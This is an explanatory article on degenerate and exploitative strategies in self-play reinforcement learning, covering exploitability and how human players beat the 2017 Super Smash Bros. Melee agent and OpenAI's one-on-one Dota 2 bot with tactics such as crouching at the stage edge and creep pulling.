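# Degenerate and exploitative strategies in self-play training

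## What is self-play, and what is a degenerate strategy?

Self-play trains a game-playing program against copies of itself, either the current version or earlier ones. It has produced some of the strongest players, human or machine, of chess, Go and several video games, but it also leaves odd gaps in their play. In 2017, two programs trained this way beat professional players, one at the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee and the other, from OpenAI, at one-on-one matches of the battle game Dota 2. Both then lost to people who tried simple tactics that training had never produced. Game designers call such tactics degenerate strategies, meaning simple, often repetitive ways of playing that win by sidestepping the contest the designers had in mind.

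### How self-play works

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, here the program that plays the game, by trial and reward. The agent observes a situation, picks an action, observes the result, and occasionally receives a number called the reward, such as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Nobody tells it which action was right. The rule it uses to pick an action in each situation is its policy. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers determine how likely each action is. Over many games, training adjusts these numbers to make an action more likely if it was followed by more reward than expected, and less likely otherwise. The goal is a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

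In a two-player game the reward depends on what the other player does, so somebody has to supply the other player. Self-play does it in a loop:

1. Copy the current policy and put the copy in the opponent's seat. One network can play both sides. In chess, to take Murphy's example, swapping the two players' pieces in the input is enough to turn a policy for White into a policy for Black.
2. Let the two play a batch of games, and score each one.
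3. Adjust the policy towards the actions that scored well, leaving the copy as it was.
4. Replace the copy with the improved policy and start again.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call the version that always trains against the latest copy "vanilla" self-play. Other versions draw opponents from a stored set of past policies, called an opponent pool. The term "self-play" is a little vague, but it usually covers training against earlier copies as well as the current one. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, complained that researchers often cited self-play but had never given it a formal model, so they supplied one.

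Self-play is appealing partly because the opponent is always about as good as the learner and improves along with it. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of related methods, makes this point about the Go program AlphaGo. A novice who loses every game to a grandmaster gets the same reward whatever he tries, so he learns very little. An opponent that is too weak is also a problem. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) first trained agents against the game's built-in computer player, and judged that these agents would not have challenged even low-level tournament players.

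Self-play also needs no record of human games. Given a simulator, it can produce as much training data as the available computing power allows. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's neural-network program of the early 1990s, reached expert level at backgammon by playing itself. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess and Go the same way and became much stronger than any human player.

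Despite these successes, steady improvement in self-play doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, because each round of the loop makes the policy better against one particular opponent, itself. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) questions the argument that a policy that keeps improving must end up optimal. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, call this reliance on itself as an opponent the method's main drawback, since the opponents an agent meets after training may behave nothing like its copies. Describing how badly the agent can do against them requires a few definitions from game theory.

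### Best response, Nash equilibrium and exploitability

A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum, and so is rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie.

A best response is the policy that scores highest against one fixed opponent. The best response to someone who always plays rock is to always play paper.

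A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each option with probability 1/3. If either player chose rock more often than paper or scissors, the other would gain by choosing paper more often.

In a two-player zero-sum game all equilibria give the first player the same expected payoff, which is the value of the game, *v*. For rock-paper-scissors *v* is 0. An equilibrium policy also carries a guarantee: on average it gets at least the value, whoever sits opposite. Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. In the form that Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use for a single player, it is

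e(π) = v − min over π′ of u(π, π′)

where π is the policy under examination, π′ runs over every policy the opponent could possibly use, and u(π, π′) is the expected payoff to π. The minimum picks out the opponent that hurts π most, which in a zero-sum game is the best response to it.

A policy that always plays rock does worst against an opponent that always plays paper. Its payoff is −1 every round, so its exploitability is e = 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest possible in this game. A policy that picks uniformly at random wins a third of the time, loses a third and ties a third against any opponent. Its average payoff is 0, so e = 0 − 0 = 0. A policy that plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60% falls in between. Its worst opponent always plays rock, which loses to paper and beats scissors. The policy's average payoff is then 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so e = 0.4.

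Many authors average exploitability over the two seats, which doesn't change its value in a symmetric game like this one. This average is zero exactly when the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, and it is still the usual measure for self-play in games of hidden information. For example, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) ranked competing self-play methods in *EMAgnet* by their exploitability on Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game for which a computer can calculate exploitability exactly.

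Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for large games, because an exact best response requires a pass through the whole tree of possible games. Timbers and colleagues put no-limit two-player Texas hold'em at about 10^160 decision points and Go at about 10^170. Researchers can instead freeze the agent and train an attacker against it. The frozen agent is part of the attacker's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The attacker's winnings, compared with the value of the game, then give a lower bound on exploitability. A winning attacker shows that the agent has a weakness, but the agent may still have one if the attacker fails.

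The guarantee also depends on the game having two players with opposed interests. MacQueen and Wright give a simple counterexample in which two players each choose *a* or *b*, and both get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. An agent trained with its own copies may settle on *a*, and a separately trained agent may settle on *b*. Each has learned an equilibrium policy that always scores 1 with its own copies, but the two agents score 0 when paired with each other.

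### Why a high win rate is a different achievement

An agent's win rate is an average over the opponents it has played, while its exploitability measures how badly it does in the worst case, across all possible opponents. An agent can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

To profit from an opponent's pattern, a program has to depart from random play, and that departure is itself a pattern that another program may exploit. Rock-paper-scissors again illustrates this. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, collected 43 programs, most of them from a tournament of the early 2000s, and ran them against each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. Uniform random play averaged 0 points a match, because in the long run it breaks even against any opponent, even one that plays only rock. A program called Phasenbott, which looked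 for patterns in its opponents' choices, averaged 232 points a match but lost to one of the other programs by about 112. The trade-off isn't absolute, since the best program, Greenberg, averaged 288 and lost by no more than about 4 to any other. However, a program built specifically to exploit Greenberg might beat it by more.

Poker shows the same gap. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs beat one another by at most 0.024 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested the second- and third-placed programs, along with some older ones, against a crude attacker that could query their action probabilities but looked only one action ahead. The attacker won several big blinds per hand. A player who immediately folds every hand loses only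 three quarters of a big blind per hand, so each of these programs would have done better against a worst-case opponent by always folding. Stronger poker programs have followed, but the tournament results alone would not have revealed this weakness.

Exploitability doesn't measure how hard an agent's weaknesses are to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats either of them every time. The strong program is clearly better because its losing line is harder to find, so they suggest also looking at how much training an attacker needs. This matters for judging the 2017 agents and their successors. It is unsurprising that some opponent can beat an agent in a complicated game, but the flaw is much more serious if an amateur can find the winning tactic in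 an afternoon.

### Who is exploiting what

The phrase "degenerate strategy" comes from game design. Salen and Zimmerman (2003), in *Breaking the Rules*, a chapter of their textbook *Rules of Play*, use it for play that breaks no rule but exploits a weakness in the design to guarantee success, such as repeating a single move to beat a fighting game. Skeleton Code Machine's *What is a degenerate game state?*, an essay on tabletop games, connects the word to mathematics, where a circle of radius zero is "degenerate" because it still satisfies the definition of a circle but has collapsed into a point. On that reading, a strategy is degenerate if it collapses the game into something simpler, whether or not it always wins.

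The looser reading fits trained agents better. The Melee agent lost to a player who crouched at the edge of the stage, a tactic that wouldn't guarantee a win against anyone else. Firoiu and colleagues call this human tactic degenerate, but the word would suit some of their own agents' play equally well, since one group of them learned to beat the built-in computer player by luring it into killing itself. The label can therefore apply to the agent or to whoever beats it, and it isn't enough to establish where the fault lies. It also tends to blur three different situations.

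Sometimes an agent wins by exploiting a quirk of the rules or the simulator that the designers did not intend or the trainers did not know about. Such an exploit tends to work against most opponents, and the remedy is to change the game. For example, human players of early editions of the card game Magic: The Gathering used card combinations that could win on the first turn, and the publisher responded by banning cards from tournaments.

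Sometimes the rules work as intended, but an agent exploits a mistake its opponent keeps making. The luring trick in Melee is an example. It works as long as the opponent keeps falling for it, but may be worthless against anyone else.

A generally strong agent can also have a blind spot that others exploit. This is a kind of situation that the agent plays badly, usually because it rarely or never came up in training. The crouching player found one. In these cases, the agent needs to be fixed rather than the game.

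These categories can overlap. Salen and Zimmerman describe a strategy game whose computer-controlled troops fall into disorder whenever they march around obstacles, so a player can win by drawing them onto rough ground. Because the opponent ships with the game, the weakness is partly a quirk of the game and partly a habit of the opponent. The practical test is whether the trick still works against a different opponent. Exploiting a habit and having a blind spot can also be the same event, seen from each player's side. They are still separate problems for whoever trains the agent, since an agent can be very good at punishing other players' mistakes and still make plenty of its own.

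Exploitability measures only the blind spots. The formula uses the rules as the software implements them, including any bugs, so an agent that wins every game through a bug no opponent can counter has an exploitability of zero. It also doesn't measure how well a policy exploits an opponent's habits. Always playing paper is the best policy against an opponent who always plays rock, but both policies have an exploitability of 1.

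## What did the Melee agent learn, and how was it beaten?

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a fighting game that Nintendo released for the GameCube in 2001 and that is still played in professional tournaments. In a one-on-one match, two characters fight on a platform in mid-air, and a player scores a knockout by sending the other character out of bounds. Each hit adds to a character's damage total, and the higher the total, the further the next hit throws the character. After a knockout, the character reappears in the middle of the stage. The first player to reach four knockouts wins a tournament game. Characters can also go over the edge without being pushed, as they do in both of the odd results that Firoiu and colleagues got from training agents on Melee.

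### The set-up

For most of the work, both players used the same character, Captain Falcon, on the same stage, Battlefield. Firoiu and colleagues picked Captain Falcon partly because he has no projectile attacks, which their software couldn't read from the game's memory. At each step, the agent received data from that memory instead of the screen image, mainly each character's position, velocity and current action. It then chose one of 54 actions, each combining one of nine control stick directions with one of five buttons or none. Skilled humans use finer stick angles. The game runs at 60 frames per second, and the agent acted on every second frame. Its reaction time was two frames, or 33 milliseconds, whereas humans need more than 200 milliseconds.

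The agent received +1 for scoring a knockout and −1 for being knocked out. Knockouts alone are too rare to learn from easily, so it also received a small reward for each point of damage dealt and an equal penalty for each point taken. The *Project Nabla writeup* (2022), which describes a later Melee agent that reused this reward, gives the amount as 0.01 per percentage point of damage. A reward two seconds away counted half as much as an immediate one, so the agent learned mostly to improve its results over the next few seconds of the fight.

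Firoiu and colleagues tried two standard learning methods. A Q-learner estimates how much future reward each action will bring in the current situation, and favours the actions with high estimates. An actor-critic trains the policy (the actor) directly, along with a second network (the critic) that predicts future reward. Training then compares each result with the critic's prediction. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 128 units each. Melee runs slowly on ordinary servers, so they ran 50 or more copies in parallel to generate enough experience.

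### Luring the computer player off the stage

The agents first played against the game's own computer player at its hardest setting. *Nintendo Super Smash Bros. Melee* (2017), a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that this opponent is a fixed program that doesn't learn. Agents trained with either method learned to beat it, and they reached similar average rewards within a day. The reward curves did not show that the two kinds of agent had learned to do quite different things.

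The actor-critics attacked and counter-attacked, much as people do. The Q-learners consistently found a trick:

1. The agent moves to the edge of the stage and waits for the computer player to attack.
2. The computer player begins a string of two attacks. The first one hits, which costs the agent a little reward.
3. The second attack misses, and the computer player goes off the stage and dies. The agent collects the full reward for a knockout.

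An example with made-up but plausible numbers shows why this increases the agent's reward. If the first attack does 10% damage, the agent loses 0.1. If the knockout comes two seconds later, it is worth 0.5 at the moment of the hit, so the sequence is worth about 0.4. To find it, the agent has to accept a small loss for a larger gain a moment later, and Firoiu and colleagues were fairly impressed that it did.

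The paper doesn't name the two attacks, but a throw followed by a charging attack called Raptor Boost is a good candidate. According to SmashWiki's player-maintained *List of flaws in artificial intelligence (SSBM)*, the computer-controlled Captain Falcon always uses Raptor Boost after a forward or downward throw, even when it takes him off the stage. The throw would land, the charge would miss, and he would fall to his death. If this is the flaw the Q-learners found, anyone can check it in the original game.

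The agent learned this trick by training against one fixed opponent that made the same mistake every time, not through self-play. An opponent that was also learning would have had a strong incentive to stop making that mistake. The Q-learners did badly at self-play in general, which Firoiu and colleagues suspect is because the estimates of future reward go out of date as the opponent changes.

Since agents trained this way were no match for human players, Firoiu and colleagues needed a better sparring partner than the computer player.

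### Two weeks of self-play and ten professionals

They therefore trained an actor-critic agent against older versions of itself. After a week it played like an expert, though repetitively, and Firoiu, a mid-level tournament player, had trouble beating it with conventional tactics. After a second week he took a copy to two major tournaments and invited professionals to play it. At one of them, Genesis 4 in San Jose, both sides played Captain Falcon, according to Quartz's news report *A Super Smash Bros playing AI has taught itself how to stomp*.

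| Player | Knockouts by the agent | Knockouts by the player | Agent's share of knockouts | Player's world rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kage | 4 | 1 | 80% | 70 |
| Zhu | 4 | 1 | 80% | 31 |
| Darkrain | 12 | 5 | 71% | 61 |
| S2J | 4 | 2 | 67% | 16 |
| Smuckers | 8 | 5 | 62% | 64 |
| Gravy | 8 | 5 | 62% | 41 |
| Redd | 12 | 8 | 60% | 59 |
| Slox | 6 | 4 | 60% | 51 |
| Crush | 3 | 2 | 60% | 49 |
| Mafia | 4 | 3 | 57% | 50 |

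The agent scored more knockouts than each of the ten players, 65 to 36 in total. If every knockout were a coin flip, a total that lopsided would come up less than once in 300 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for the overall result. The results against individual players are much weaker evidence. Some players consider S2J the best Captain Falcon in the world, but the agent's 4–2 result against him comes from one short game, and coin flips would give a result at least that good about a third of the time. Firoiu and colleagues also describe the table as "some results", from professionals who were willing to play.

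A bigger worry is reaction speed. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, wasn't surprised by the result because, he says, fighting games depend very little on long-term planning and very much on quick reactions. He is quoted in MIT CSAIL's *AI beats pros at Super Smash Bros*, an article by the laboratory where Firoiu did the work. Firoiu and colleagues reply that Captain Falcon is about the worst of the popular characters for exploiting fast reactions, since his attacks take around 250 milliseconds to become dangerous. That reduces the advantage, but the agent can still dodge or counter a human's attack sooner than any human could.

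*At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018), a follow-up, gives some idea of how much speed mattered. They delayed each of the agent's actions by about 200 milliseconds by putting it in a queue. This is hard for the agent because it has to choose an action for a situation it hasn't seen yet. They gave it a second network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. With six actions in the queue, the agent runs this prediction six times, then chooses a move for the state it expects to be in.

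The delayed agents played Professor Pro, the top player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world. An agent without the prediction network lost all six of its games. The agent with it lost 3–5, and a version with a slightly longer delay lost 2–5. This is only 21 games against one person, but the 2017 agent had beaten ten professionals, so the losses suggest that a good part of its success came from its reflexes.

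Playing against equally fast copies also gave the agent an odd style. It often used the forward smash, a slow and powerful attack that professionals avoid because a miss leaves the attacker open for too long. It also jumped off the stage to stomp on opponents who were already falling, whereas a human would usually stay safely on the platform. Even so, Gravy, one of the better-known Captain Falcon players, lost to it 5–8 and told Quartz, "I am not sure if anyone could beat it."

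### Crouching at the edge

One player found a way to beat the agent by crouching at the edge of the stage and staying there. The agent did not attack, behaved strangely for a while and eventually fell off the opposite side, knocking itself out. Firoiu told MIT CSAIL that the opponent has to crouch "for a long period of time" before this happens. Firoiu and colleagues don't name the player or report how often the trick worked, and Quartz reported that no professional beat the agent consistently. The episode shows that the weakness existed, but not how reliably players could use it to win matches.

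This is close to the Q-learners' trick with the roles reversed. In both cases one player waits near the edge and the other dies without being hit. Crouching takes almost no skill, and the agent's 33-millisecond reaction time doesn't help it against a player who isn't attacking.

Firoiu and colleagues suggest that the cause was a lack of diversity in training: the network had played only older copies of itself, and because none of them crouched at the edge for long, it never learned how to respond to that. They call this a hypothesis and report no direct test of it. They could have counted how often long crouches occurred in the training games, or continued training the same network against an opponent that crouches and checked whether the problem went away.

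The hypothesis is still plausible, given how the agents explored. At each step they took a random action 2% of the time, and training also pushed the policy towards randomness. But randomness in single steps rarely produces a sustained tactic. At 30 decisions a second, crouching for three seconds takes about 90 crouching decisions in a row, and rewarding a copy for dealing damage doesn't encourage it to make them. Firoiu and colleagues similarly noticed that many of their agents looked quite random on average yet played very repetitively. On most frames the choice of action hardly matters, for instance because the character is in the middle of an attack it can't cancel, so the randomness mostly had no effect.

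A later section covers why such gaps arise in general. At least two other things may have contributed to this agent's gaps.

One reason the agent responded poorly to crouching opponents is that its network had no memory. It received the recent state of the game, picked an action and started afresh at the next step, so it couldn't detect that its opponent had been crouching for ten seconds or that its own last few moves had achieved nothing. Firoiu and colleagues tried to train networks with memory but couldn't get a competent one. Memory alone probably wouldn't have been enough, though, because the agent would still have needed experience against crouching opponents to learn a good response.

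The other is reaction speed again. *FootsiesGym* (2026) compares two self-play policies in a much simpler fighting game, one with no action delay and one with a delay of 12 frames. The policy without a delay did well against an opponent that pressed buttons at random but was brittle in general. The delayed policy did worse against random play but almost always beat an opponent that did nothing. One possible reading is that an agent with instant reactions can learn to wait and respond, which leaves it with no plan when the opponent gives it nothing to respond to. Firoiu described the Melee agent as sometimes "very conservative and unwilling to attack until it sees there's a opening". But the games are different, and nobody has reported running the same comparison on the crouching problem in Melee.

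### Six characters instead of one

Firoiu and colleagues had another reason to want more variety. Their agent had only learned to play as Captain Falcon, against Captain Falcon, on Battlefield, and it played much worse if any of these changed. They first tried to train a single network to play several characters. This mostly failed, because the network used the few moves that were good for all of them instead of adapting its strategy to the character it was controlling. They compare this to image-generating networks that produce a blurry average of their training pictures.

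Firoiu and colleagues then gave each character its own network, and trained six (Fox, Falco, Sheik, Marth, Peach and Captain Falcon) against one another for several days. They called the results "fairly good", and the networks became a challenge for Firoiu to play against. None of the six showed the earlier agent's strange behaviour. The researchers suspect that facing different opponents added enough uncertainty to training to get rid of it.

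They then kept the six networks as a fixed benchmark and trained new networks against them. New networks often learned faster when they started from one that could already play another character. For example, a Falco network needed 35 hours to break even with the benchmark from scratch, but only 2 hours when it started from a network for Fox, a very similar character. Captain Falcon took 53 hours from scratch and 9 to 13 hours from the other characters' networks. None of the new networks found a degenerate way to beat the benchmark, so Firoiu and colleagues "tentatively declare that weakness resolved".

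This test deserves some weight because it in effect attacks frozen agents with newly trained ones. The learning method matters in such a search, since only the Q-learners had found the computer player's flaw. Firoiu and colleagues trained both Q-learners and actor-critics against the benchmark. However, the new networks were trained to do well against all six opponents, so a trick that worked on only one of them would have earned much less than against a single target.

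A curious player at a tournament found the original weakness, which two weeks of self-play hadn't exposed. Firoiu and colleagues report no comparable test of the six networks, in which good players try to make them misbehave. They also didn't train, say, six separate Captain Falcon networks against one another, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement came from having different characters or from having opponents that weren't copies of the learner. Older copies alone were clearly not enough, since the original agent had trained against those.

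### Later Melee agents

Firoiu's original agent, nicknamed Phillip, is no longer in development. Its page, *The Phillip AI*, directs readers to a successor that starts from recordings of human games. These became plentiful after 2019 thanks to Slippi, a set of community tools that added online play and saved every match frame by frame. Behavioural cloning uses the recordings to train a network to predict what the human player pressed in each situation. Reinforcement learning through self-play can then improve the network's play.

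*Project Nabla* (2022) used this recipe with nearly 100,000 recordings. Its network for Falco won less than 30% of its games against the hardest computer player after cloning, and more than 80% after self-play. The developer then let the public play the agents through the streaming site Twitch, where people played thousands of games in a few weeks. This was a far larger test against humans than the 2017 agent had, but most of the players were anonymous viewers, and the agents played at about the level of a weak tournament player.

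The most common complaints were that the agents rarely tried to stop opponents from getting back onto the stage and that they overused smash attacks, which are easy to punish. The *Project Nabla writeup* attributes the smash attacks to the agents' fast reactions, with a delay of two frames, and to their failure to punish missed attacks the way professionals do. If the opposing copy doesn't punish misses, a risky attack looks better in training than it is. Quartz had described the same heavy use of smash attacks in the 2017 agent, so starting from human games did not remove it.

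Project Nabla's agents trained only against the latest version of themselves, and with some characters the policies collapsed into what the developer calls "undesirable behaviors". The developer suggests fixing this by bringing back older opponents or training a varied population of agents.

Firoiu's own successor to the original agent is Phillip II. On its GitHub page, *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)*, Firoiu, posting as vladfi1, explains that cloning makes it "play a lot more like a human" than the original. He has occasionally let people play it on Twitch, but he is reluctant to release the trained agents in case people use them in online matches. The page gives no match record or list of weaknesses, so readers can't judge from it whether Phillip II is harder to exploit than its predecessor.

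Other recent work leaves out self-play. Hamelink (2025), in *Transfer Learning on Character Matchups in Super Smash Bros. Melee*, trained agents purely by imitation and tested them as Fox against a computer-controlled Fox at the hardest level. The agent trained only on games between two Foxes did best, and all the others won less than half their games, even after some extra training on Fox. An earlier imitation agent by Eric Gu, a machine-learning researcher, won about 95% of its games in the same match-up. These win rates are a useful check of basic competence, but they are weak evidence about blind spots. The 2017 agents also beat the hardest computer player, some of them by letting it jump off the stage.

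## What beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bots, and did wider training help?

There is much more evidence on how people beat the other agent of 2017, OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot. OpenAI let visitors to a tournament play more than 1,000 games against it, then published the tactics that won. In 2019 the company let anyone on the internet play OpenAI Five, a far stronger successor that plays five against five.

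### The one-on-one game

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls a hero, and each team tries to destroy the Ancient, a building in the other team's base. Three lanes connect the bases, and towers guard them. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down the lanes in waves from each base and attack any enemy unit or building they meet. A player who lands the killing blow on an enemy creep (a "last hit") earns gold, which buys items that make the hero stronger.

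A one-on-one match uses only the middle lane, and both players control the same hero, Shadow Fiend. A player wins by killing the enemy hero twice or destroying one tower. Peng (2018), in *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery*, gives this rule for the bot's matches, and GosuGamers' *DAC 2017 Envy, Suma1L and RTZ eliminated in the first round* (2017) lists it for a professional tournament in March 2017. Shadow Fiend's main weapon is the raze, an explosion on the ground at a set distance in front of the hero. It does a lot of damage but is fairly tricky to land, according to MCV's *OpenAI Dota 2 bot beats Dendi in showmatch at The International*.

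One of the tactics that beat the bot upsets the usual balance between the two sides' creeps. Early in the game, a tower is too dangerous for a hero to attack alone, so players need their creeps to reach it and absorb its fire. Normally the two sides' creeps meet in the middle of the lane and kill each other at about the same rate, so neither tower is in much danger.

### Self-play with some coaching

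OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes the bot's training as self-play with small amounts of "coaching". The bot read the state of the game through Valve's programming interface. It received rewards for winning and for simpler measures, such as health and last hits.

The coaching included a whitelist of a few dozen item builds, which are lists of what a hero should buy. Copies of the bot used these builds in training, and OpenAI picked one for the matches against humans. The bot therefore didn't work out what to buy, and in training it never faced an opponent using a build that wasn't on the list.

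At the start of a match, a good player walks in front of their own creeps to slow them down, so that the two waves meet closer to that player's tower. This is called creep blocking, and because it happens before the opponent appears, OpenAI also trained it as a separate task with its own reward.

In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, recalled that he first trained a network to copy creep blocking from recordings of human games, and that a colleague then improved it with reinforcement learning. His account differs slightly from OpenAI's first announcement of the bot, *Dota 2* (2017), which said that the bot learned from scratch and "does not use imitation learning". Either the tournament bot used a different creep block, or the announcement left something out.

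The bot improved quickly. In early July 2017 it barely won its first game against OpenAI's semi-professional tester. A month later OpenAI took it to The International, the year's biggest Dota 2 tournament, and invited professionals to play it backstage. The ratings below use the game's matchmaking scale, on which 99.99% of players were under 7,500.

| Date in August 2017 | Opponent | Rating | Bot's wins | Bot's losses |
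|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Blitz (former professional) | 6,200 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | CC&C | 8,900 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | Sumail | 8,300 | 6 | 0 |
| 11 | Dendi (on the main stage) | 7,300 | 2 | 0 |

The bot won 26 of those games and lost one. Sumail, a top one-on-one player, called the 10 August version unbeatable but went 2–1 against the previous day's version. The bot kept training throughout the week, and the version that beat Dendi won 60% of its games against the version from the day before.

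Fast reactions helped the bot, as they did the Melee agent. OpenAI's *OpenAI Five* (2018) gives the bot's reaction time as 67 milliseconds, about a quarter of a human's.

### An early wand

Pajkatt's win depended on a cheap item called the magic wand. The wand stores a charge each time a visible enemy nearby uses an ability. According to Dota Coach's *Magic Wand*, its owner can then spend all the charges at once and get back 15 health and 15 mana (the resource that pays for abilities) for each. The win went roughly like this:

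1. Pajkatt buys the wand early. The bot's razes fill it with charges.
2. Pajkatt lures the bot into a fight. The bot is usually very good at judging who will win one, and it accepts.
3. During the fight, Pajkatt heals with the wand and with faerie fires, another healing item, and survives longer than the bot.

Ten wand charges restore 150 health. The bot had never had to account for this extra health when estimating who would win, because the whitelist didn't contain an early wand. In the interview with Y Combinator, OpenAI researcher Szymon Sidor said Pajkatt had built up more charges than the bot had ever encountered, and called the omission a small bug in the set-up.

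Wands themselves weren't unusual, although OpenAI describes the build that way. In the March tournament that GosuGamers covered, a player called Miracle- beat Arteezy with the help of a wand holding 17 charges, and both players in another match bought one. The blind spot came from a human-written list, and ordinary professional play would have exposed it.

That night, the team fixed this by adding the build to the whitelist, so that copies of the bot would sometimes use it against each other. Training resumed at about 11 the next morning, and the bot learned from experience how a wand affects a fight. It won all 18 of the later games in the table, though OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone tried an early wand again.

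### Razes from out of sight

Sumail noticed that the bot had started casting razes from places where its opponent couldn't see it. OpenAI hadn't known why this would help. A wand gains no charge from an ability its owner doesn't see, so the bot could do damage without adding to the healing its opponent could get from the wand.

This was an intended mechanic, not a bug. The Dota 2 Wiki lists it among the changes to the magic stick, a component of the wand, which stopped gaining charges from spells that enemies cast under the "fog of war", the part of the map a team can't see. The trick therefore counts as an exploit only in the sense that the trainers were unaware of the mechanic. It denies charges to anyone who carries a wand, so it doesn't depend on a mistake by the opponent.

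The timing suggests a link between the hidden razes and Pajkatt's win. A raze cast out of sight doesn't add a charge to the opponent's stick or wand, and OpenAI had added the early wand only on Monday night. Sumail was pointing out the hidden razes by Thursday, so the bot may have picked up the habit in those three days by playing against copies that now carried wands. But OpenAI doesn't say when the habit first appeared, and the bot could also have learned it because a raze from out of sight is harder to dodge.

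### A bait that worked on other bots

On Wednesday 9 August, three hours before Arteezy was due, OpenAI found that the newest version of its bot lost a lot of health during the first wave of creeps for no apparent reason. The semi-professional tester said it was completely broken and attacked, expecting an easy kill, but the bot fought back and won. According to Brockman, the tester lost five games this way before working out how to exploit the bot's behavior.

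The bot had learned to look weak so that its opponents would attack too early. This worked in training because the copies it played against did attack. A patient opponent could hold back and keep the health advantage the bot had given them. Brockman judged it a bad strategy against very good players. As a crude first fix, a colleague joined two bots together, so that Monday's version played the first wave and the new version took over afterwards. The combined bot was ready 20 minutes before Arteezy arrived.

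Meanwhile, OpenAI kept training the new version. After about three more hours of self-play, the baiting had gone because the bot's copies had learned to counter it. Self-play could correct this problem because the opponents were learning from the same games, and baiting lowered the bot's results once they stopped falling for it. By contrast, longer training could never have produced an early wand without a change to the whitelist.

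### More than 1,000 games against the public

OpenAI then set up computers at the tournament and let visitors try to beat the bot by any means they liked, with 50 rare in-game items as prizes. All 50 were gone by the end of the day, and Dot Esports reported that non-professionals had won them. If each prize stood for one win, the bot lost at least about 5% of its games, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of wins.

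OpenAI sorted the successful tactics into three types. The strangest was creep pulling, which Vazquez (2017), in *Watch An A.I. Demolish A Pro Player At Dota 2*, also describes:

1. The player walks past the bot's outer towers to the place where its creeps first appear.
2. The new creeps chase the player instead of marching down the lane.
3. The player leads them around the map and returns for each new wave, until dozens of creeps are following.
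4. The player's own creeps now meet no resistance in the lane. They walk up to the bot's tower and attack it, wave after wave.
5. The tower falls, and the player wins without having fought the bot.

A wave of about four creeps leaves every 30 seconds, so gathering two dozen takes about three minutes. During that time, the player earns almost no gold and wins no fights. A copy of the bot would have had little reason to keep this up during training, since the rewards for last hits and health favour staying in the lane. The bot had therefore probably never faced a steady stream of creeps at its tower with no enemy hero to fight. A human would see the tower losing health and stay to defend it.

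A second group of players bought two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace. The orb's poison slows anyone its owner hits, and the lace makes its owner faster. Together they give the player a large speed advantage at the very start, when heroes have little health, so the player can keep hitting the bot as it retreats and get a quick first kill. A second kill wins the match, but the player still has to use the early lead to get it against a bot that is otherwise superb at fighting.

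Players got the remaining wins by landing three to five razes within a short time at level 1, before either hero had gained any experience. OpenAI says this takes a lot of skill, and that several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it.

OpenAI calls all three strategies "exploits", which hides an important difference in how familiar they were to the bot and how much skill they required. Creep pulling was unfamiliar to the bot and required patience more than skill. The bot probably lost to orb of venom with wind lace for the same reason it lost to the early wand, because it hadn't seen the purchase before, though the player also needed some skill to win. Razes were thoroughly familiar because copies of the bot cast them at each other all the time, so a player who won with them had mostly outplayed the bot for a few seconds.

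OpenAI wrote that fixing all of these problems for one-on-one play would be similar to fixing the wand problem. That seems right for the two items, which the trainers can add to a list. It is less obvious for creep pulling, which would require a training opponent that runs in circles for several minutes, or for the razes, where nothing was missing from training.

Playing strangely wasn't always enough to win, either. The Dota personality SirActionSlacks tried to distract the bot with a rush of couriers (the units that carry items to heroes), but this didn't work, although Vazquez joked that one only has to do "something really weird". Not every later win came from a trick. In November 2017, Sidor said that one professional was winning perhaps 30% of games after playing hundreds of them. According to Sidor, this player hadn't found ways to exploit the bot, but had become about as good as the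 bot at its own style.

OpenAI's description of the bot changed within a week. On 11 August it announced that the bot had learned through self-play "to improvise in response to unfamiliar situations" and was "undefeated" against many top professionals. On 16 August it reported Pajkatt's win and wrote that the bot "can still be confused in situations very different from what it's seen". The two accounts are compatible if "unfamiliar" means a new position in a familiar kind of fight, which the bot did handle well against professionals. But OpenAI did not mention this limit in the first announcement, and readers could easily have concluded that the bot could handle the sort of situation that beat it.

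### OpenAI Five and its older opponents

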